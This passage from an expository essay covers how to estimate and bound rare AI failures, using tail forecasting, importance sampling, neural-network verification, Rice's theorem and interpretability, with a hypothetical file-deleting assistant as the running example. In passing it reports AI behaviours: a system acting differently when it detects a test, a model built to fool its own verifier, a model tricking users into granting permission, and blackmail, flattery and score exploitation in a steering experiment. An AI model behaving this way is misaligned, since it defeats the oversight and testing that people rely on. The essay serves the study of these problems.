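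Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict failures in sets of queries much larger than the ones they tested. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's reply to it shows a given behaviour. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They converted each elicitation probability P into a score,

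ψ = −ln(−ln P),

and fitted a straight line between the ten highest scores in a small test set and the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a larger set.

Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so extending the line gives 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A tester who ran each of the thousand queries once would probably see no failure, even though the worst query in the largest set is predicted to produce one about one time in ten.

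Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider comparison with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72 per cent did. The average error there was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Underestimates, which give a developer false confidence, made up 34 per cent of the forecasts, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

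Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but misses the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

The method assumes that the worst queries in a large set continue the trend of the worst ones in a small set. That assumption fails if a model behaves well except when a query contains one particular phrase, because the ten highest scores among a thousand ordinary queries would not reveal the exception. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also checked forecasts only for sets up to a thousand times larger than the test set, whereas a popular service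 might receive a million times as many queries.

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make the failure more common in testing and then correct the estimate. Suppose full disks and "old" folders occur together in one session in a million, and the assistant always deletes files when they do. If a tester makes the combination occur in one session in a hundred, she should see about 100 deletions in 10,000 sessions. Since she made the combination 10,000 times more common, she counts each deletion as 1/10,000 of a failure. Her estimate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, which is the true rate.

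Wu and Hilton tested the idea on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. They chose words that the models would produce on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and checked the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling came closest to the true rates, but the tester has to know which conditions to make more common. If her search never finds a failure, the estimate is likely to be zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that needs no example of the failure. They fitted a probability distribution to the models' internal activity and extended it to values they had not observed. This was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

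Research in 2026 has moved to larger models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample harmful replies from that version, and reweight them to estimate how often the original would produce them. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift their sampling towards unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure.

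Reichherzer and colleagues use the model as it was before safety training. If p_before and p_after are the probabilities of the next token before and after that training, they define a family of models by

log p_α = log p_before + α(log p_before − log p_after) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the untrained one. Positive values go further in the opposite direction from the training, which should make the suppressed failure more common.

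In their main example, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to compare secret passwords without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. Neither the trained nor the untrained model typically fails in 2,000 runs, but at α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. The researchers can also estimate how fast the failure rate changes with α from the token probabilities in those failures, which lets them extend a line from that one batch back to α = −1. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The method estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 from around a thousand graded runs, whereas direct counting can take hundreds of thousands.

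The researchers acknowledge that the line isn't mathematically guaranteed to stay straight all the way. They could check it only where they could count failures directly, so its accuracy at one in a billion is unknown. The method also estimates how rare a failure is only if the tester has already described that failure precisely enough for a program to recognise. It isn't designed to find failures she hasn't thought of.

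### What the bound takes for granted

The 3/n bound doesn't require a theory of how the assistant works, but it does require assumptions about the tests. The first is that the tests are drawn from the conditions in which the assistant will be used. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An average over all customers is little help in predicting how the assistant will behave for the accountant who labels every archive "old".

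Small changes in use weaken the bound by a limited amount. If no kind of session becomes more than five times as common as it was in the sample, the failure rate can't rise more than fivefold, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 200. But no such limit applies to kinds of sessions that could not have appeared in the sample, such as those involving a tool the company adds later. Signs that a session is a test cause the same problem, as they did for Santos-Grueiro's simulated agent, because they make every test differ from real use.

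The sessions must also be independent. Suppose the tester draws 3,000 sessions from 30 customers, 100 from each, and whether the assistant deletes files depends entirely on how a customer has set up the computer. She has only 30 independent observations, so the bound on the share of customers with a bad set-up is about 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

Companies make a similar mistake when they multiply the failure rates of two safeguards, because both can fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this applies even to programs written by separate teams, because some inputs are harder than others, and one program's failure suggests that the input is hard for the other too. If the assistant attempts a wrongful deletion in one session in 1,000, and a second model misses one in 1,000, multiplication gives one bad outcome in a million sessions. But suppose 1 per cent of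 sessions are hard, and each safeguard fails independently in 10 per cent of those and never in the rest. Each then fails once in 1,000 sessions, but both fail once in 10,000, a hundred times the rate that multiplication gives.

The third assumption is that the system stays fixed. Suppose a tester finds a deletion in session 2,000, the developers correct the fault, and the next 1,000 sessions all pass. The new version then has 1,000 passes, not 2,999. The earlier passes count only if the correction broke nothing else, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a program. Retraining a language model to fix one fault can change its behaviour in situations very different from the one where the fault appeared.

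A test result is also misleading if a company tests many versions and releases the first that passes. Suppose it tests 20 versions on 3,000 sessions each, and every version fails on average once in 1,000 sessions. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one version passes all 3,000. The company could then announce "below 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence" about a version that is no better than the other 19. To avoid this, it has to report how many versions it tested or test the chosen one again on fresh sessions.

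Finally, the bound applies only to sessions drawn at random, and attackers choose their prompts deliberately. Jones and colleagues exclude adversaries who adapt their queries to the model's replies, and Wu and Hilton give such adversaries as a reason to care about rare failures. A prompt that turns up in one ordinary session in a billion will almost certainly not appear in a sample of 3 million, but an attacker may find it in an afternoon by repeatedly changing whatever came closest to working. If the attacker then posts it online, thousands of other people can use it the next day.

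## Examining the system's internals and proving properties

A prompt that makes the assistant misbehave may be too rare to appear in any sample. But the assistant's parameters, which the developer has, already determine its response to that prompt. Anyone who could work out the response from the parameters would not have to wait for the prompt to appear.

### What makes the glass brittle

Philosophers once disagreed about whether every disposition needs a "categorical basis", a present state inside the thing that explains the disposition. Price, and apparently Ryle, denied that it does, and Geach replied with the case of the magnet. David Armstrong's *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) gave the most influential defense of categorical bases. As Place explains, Armstrong held that dispositions cause their manifestations. Causes must exist before their effects, so a pane must already be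 brittle when the stone arrives, and Armstrong identified this brittleness with the pane's molecular structure. He also took beliefs and desires to be states of the brain.

Ryle thought that only events could be causes, so he counted the blow that breaks a glass as a cause of the breakage, but didn't count the glass's brittleness as one. Place rejects this, because the glass would not have broken if it had been less brittle. But he also argues that the brittleness is distinct from the glass's internal structure, just as an engine's horsepower is distinct from the internal structure that causes it.

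A tester can use either view, because on both, someone who understands the structure well enough can predict the behaviour. Suppose the file assistant were an ordinary forty-line program. Only one line changes or deletes files, and the line above it stops the program unless the user has clicked "Allow" for that file. Anyone who reads the program knows what it will do on full disks, in "old" folders and in every other condition. One finding about the causal basis settles every conditional on the list. A language model has no such line, so a developer has to derive its behaviour from billions of numbers.

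### Three cases for every real number

For a very small network, this is easy. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Take a network with one input and two of these units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The claim to prove is that f(x) is at most 1 for every real number x. Testing can't exhaust the real numbers, but each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on. This leaves three cases:

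- If x ≤ 0, both units are off, so f(x) = 0.
- If 0 < x ≤ 1, only the first unit is on, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1.
- If x > 1, both units are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Every real number falls under one of these cases, so the claim is true. The second unit can't be on while the first is off, because x would have to be both above 1 and no greater than 0.

The proof works from the formula, so it can find failures that tests miss. Suppose someone adds a third unit:

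g(x) = f(x) + ReLU(x − 1,000,000).

f and g give the same result on every test with x up to a million. But the new unit adds a fourth case to the proof, x > 1,000,000, where g(x) = 1 + (x − 1,000,000), which is greater than 1.

Each extra unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, which is too many to check one by one.

### How a verifier works

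Programs called verifiers try to avoid most of these cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the procedure. The user first writes a specification, which consists of a set of inputs X and a property ψ that the output must have:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)).

This has the same form as the universal reading of a dispositional claim, with X in place of the condition space. The verifier searches X for a counterexample, an input whose output lacks the property. Finding one refutes the claim, and showing that none exists proves it.

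Suppose the user wants to prove that f(x) ≤ 1 for every x from −1 to 2. The method that takes the least computation finds the range of each unit separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so f(x) is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because it combines the first unit's largest value with the second unit's smallest, and no single x produces both.

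A method called CROWN replaces each unit with straight lines that lie above and below it, which lets it account for both units depending on the same x. For x from −1 to 2, ReLU(x) is never above ⅔(x + 1), and ReLU(x − 1) is never below ⅔(x − 1). Subtracting the second line from the first gives f(x) ≤ 4/3. No other slope for the lower line gives a better bound, so the verifier still can't prove the claim.

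The verifier therefore splits the range at 0, where the first unit switches on. From −1 to 0, both units are off and f(x) = 0. From 0 to 2, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(x − 1) is at least x − 1, so f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1, which completes the proof. On a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting and bounding until it has settled every piece or run out of time.

Methods that only calculate bounds are sound, meaning they never prove a false claim, but incomplete, meaning they sometimes return "unknown". Adding the splitting step can make a verifier complete, so that it always reaches an answer given enough time.

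Proving that a network has a given property may take a very long time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof translates 3-SAT, a family of logic puzzles, into questions about networks, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve all those puzzles fast. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a worse result for one idealised version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Verifying simple properties of these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. As Großmann notes, these results describe the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to verify.

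### The largest networks

The annual VNN-COMP competition shows what verifiers attempt in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 30 sets, with 3,618 individual claims to prove or refute. In both years the largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The small Llama model in Santos-Grueiro's experiment has more than twenty times as many parameters.

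A network can be on the list without anyone having proved the claims proposed about it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a completed proof for a smaller image classifier from the 2024 competition, with about 3.8 million parameters. They also tried to ease the requirement, in standard verifiers, that all of a network's weights fit on one graphics processor. Dividing the calculation between two processors nearly halved the peak memory for one very wide network. But this method relied partly on the easily computed separate ranges, and in a six-layer network it shifted the bounds by 750 or more. Another method left the bounds unchanged but saved less memory.

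The claims are also narrow. Most concern local robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the same answer for every image very close to a given one. The 2026 competition included two vision transformers, which read images of 3,072 colour values. The claims allowed each value to change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Each claim therefore covers at most three of the 256 levels for each value, and covering every possible image would take around 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ such proofs. Because transformers are hard to verify, the proposers kept the models to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the models classify only about 60 per cent of images correctly.

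Wider claims are possible when a network has few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, which help aircraft avoid collisions, have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write specifications that cover whole ranges of flight situations.

A proof is also only as reliable as the verifier that produces it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, can report a claim as proved after searching sampled inputs and finding no violation. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound", and a company that relied on them would still be relying on tests.

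Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the specification's limits, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rule in 2026, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results can still depend on how a particular computer does the arithmetic.

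### What a proof about the file assistant would need

To verify the company's promise, someone has to express "never deletes a file without permission" as a formula. A program can check the log for delete commands, but checking for permission is harder because there is no agreed formula for deciding whether "clear out my downloads" permits the assistant to empty the folder. Großmann points out that intentions can't be observed directly, and that people can describe almost any harmful result as "unintended" afterwards unless they fixed the intention beforehand.

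The company could train a second network to judge whether the user gave permission, then try to prove that the assistant never deletes a file when that network detects no permission. One set of problems in VNN-COMP already uses a second network this way. It concerns a network that generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance. It is hard to write a formula for how far away a vehicle in a picture looks, so the proposers added a second network that estimates the distance. A proof would show that this estimate stays close to the request, but the estimate might be wrong. Similarly, even with a proof, the file assistant could delete a file without permission if the second network mistakenly detected permission.

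Defining the set of inputs that a proof must cover is another obstacle. A verifier can allow every colour in a picture to change slightly, but words don't change by small amounts. The competition's sentence classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, receives each sentence as 30 numbers, so a verifier can work with a small range around each number. But those ranges may leave out a sentence that has the same meaning and quite different numbers. A proof about the file assistant would have to cover requests in any wording, together with the files, the tools and the earlier conversation.

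The company has a better chance of proving something about the software around the model. Großmann accepts that people can specify some narrow targets, such as restricting an agent to approved actions. Suppose a small program sits between the model and the disk, and passes on a delete command only if the user has clicked "Allow" for that file. The company can prove that the model's delete commands reach the disk only with the user's approval by checking two cases, one with a click and one without. The proof doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it holds for every prompt and every model, as long as the small program works as described and nothing bypasses it.

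This proves a useful property of the product but nothing about the model's own disposition, which the small program merely masks. A model disposed to destroy files might overwrite them with blanks or mislead the user into clicking "Allow". The company would have to extend both the program and the specification to rule these out.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

An assistant that can write programs, run them and store the results is part of a larger program. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if some programs have a given property of input and output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

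*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to any AGI that is Turing-complete, or able to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. It concludes that any non-trivial alignment property of such a system is undecidable. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues for a similar conclusion by constructing a model that any program meant to verify alignment would misclassify. Such a model could run the verifier on its own code and misbehave if and only if the verifier classified it as aligned.

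These results matter less to the company than they may seem to, because Rice's theorem, like Howden's, concerns procedures that must work for every program, and the company needs a proof about only one. For example, despite Rice's theorem, we can be sure that a program that ignores its input and prints "No" never deletes a file. Undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions, so calling a question about one particular system undecidable is misleading.

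Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't cover a bare language model with a fixed context window and no random sampling. An assistant with unlimited storage could fall under the theorem, but the company could still design it so that a proof is possible.

The theorem covers only behaviour, as the 2026 paper notes. Properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, can be decidable. Containing a check for a click is also a property of the description, and anyone can find that check in the forty-line program by reading the code. They can then prove how the program behaves. Engineers can therefore avoid the limit by writing programs in forms they know how to verify, but developers do not train language models that way.

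The same paper uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some true claims about an AI system's safety have no proof within a given formal framework. The argument does not show whether the claim about deleting files is one of them.

### Looking inside without a proof

Interpretability researchers try to find out what the parts of a network represent and how they affect its output. Their findings can help predict behaviour in untested conditions, even without a proof. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether language models would answer correctly on tasks such as manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checks whether the model has formed the key internal variables that help cause its answer, and the other makes predictions from the values of those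 variables. On examples unlike those used to develop the predictors, both methods did better than methods that ignored which internal features play a causal role.

This result makes sense if the causal basis stays the same while the surroundings change. Suppose a tester finds two internal signals that predict when the file assistant will spare a file. One tracks whether the user has given permission, and the assistant uses it to decide. The other responds to polite language, and in her tests the users who refused permission happened to be polite. When she tests the assistant with rude users, only the first signal is likely to keep predicting whether it spares a file.

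Huang and colleagues report how well their methods rank correct answers above incorrect ones, using the same kind of score as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues. This score does not give an error rate, so to calculate one, a developer must also choose a threshold for raising an alarm, then count the missed failures and false alarms.

Suppose an internal warning signal appears in 95 per cent of sessions that lead to a wrongful deletion and in 1 per cent of all other sessions. If one session in 10,000 leads to a wrongful deletion, a million sessions contain 100 of them. The signal catches 95 and raises 9,999 false alarms. Among sessions without the signal, about 1 in 198,000 leads to a wrongful deletion, and supporting that rate by random sampling alone would take nearly 600,000 passes. The signal is valuable, but the company learned the 95 per cent figure from a finite set of sessions, and the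 assistant might delete files by a different internal route in a new kind of session.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) discusses a related weakness that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein identified. Researchers sometimes train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. If they judge the probe only by its accuracy, they can't rule out that it learned something that merely accompanies truth in their examples, so Goodman's problem applies to internal activity too.

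Changing a system's internal activity gives better evidence than only reading it. Zare cites an experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues altered representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed how often it resorted to blackmail, flattered users or exploited flaws in the scoring of its tasks. The experiment shows that these representations help cause the behaviour, but not that they are the only cause or that leaving them in a safe state would prevent blackmail in every condition.

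### Three questions about dispositions

Researchers disagree about whether testers need to look inside a system. Santos-Grueiro argues that behavioural tests alone cannot restore verifiability when a system responds to signs that it is being tested, and that testers would need information beyond inputs and outputs. Voudouris and colleagues say that measuring dispositions is "logically independent" of interpretability. They agree that every disposition has a causal basis, but say a tester can discover how difficult a sum must be before a model fails without knowing why it fails. Zare argues that different dispositions could produce the same outputs under the sampled conditions, and considers interpretability necessary but not sufficient.

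Zare draws on Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and a merely continent one. Both do the right thing, but the continent person must overcome a contrary desire. Zare asks what it would take for an AI system to have what Aristotle called a *hexis*, a stable disposition of character. A system might behave well because it has a stable grasp of the relevant value, or because it has learned to recognise when it is being evaluated.

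Zare proposes distinguishing the two by disturbing a system's internal activity for a sustained period, then stopping and measuring how the system recovers in contexts that don't repeat the original instructions. Researchers would do the same to a control system that behaved identically in the evaluation but had acquired its behaviour in another way. If both recovered in the same way, the test would have failed to distinguish them. Recovery alone would not show that a system was good, because a bad disposition can be just as stable.

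These positions mostly answer different questions. Santos-Grueiro asks whether test results can single out one complete account of how a system behaves. Voudouris and colleagues ask how the chance of a behaviour changes with features a tester can measure and vary. Zare asks what inside the system produces its behaviour, and whether it would still produce good behaviour if circumstances changed.

The assistant that wrongly classed the delete command as unavailable spares files only because of that error. If it would spare them in every condition in C, then on Ryle's account it has the disposition the company promises, just like an assistant that checks for permission. Zare would say the two have different dispositions, much as Armstrong would point to their different internal states.

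The positions come closest to conflicting over untested conditions. Voudouris and colleagues hope to extrapolate to these conditions from a response function, while Santos-Grueiro's theorem allows that another system could fit the same test results and behave differently there. Extrapolation is reasonable if the tester has identified and varied the features that matter, including any sign that the session is a test. If that sign was present in every test, the tester has good reason to look for an internal mechanism that responds to it.

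Access to the internals changes the problem that Santos-Grueiro describes. If two assistants produce identical test results but would behave differently in use, their parameters or the programs around them must differ, and a developer with full access can inspect both. The developer must still work out from them how each assistant would behave. The complexity results suggest that this may take impractically long for a large network, and interpretability research can so far do only part of it.
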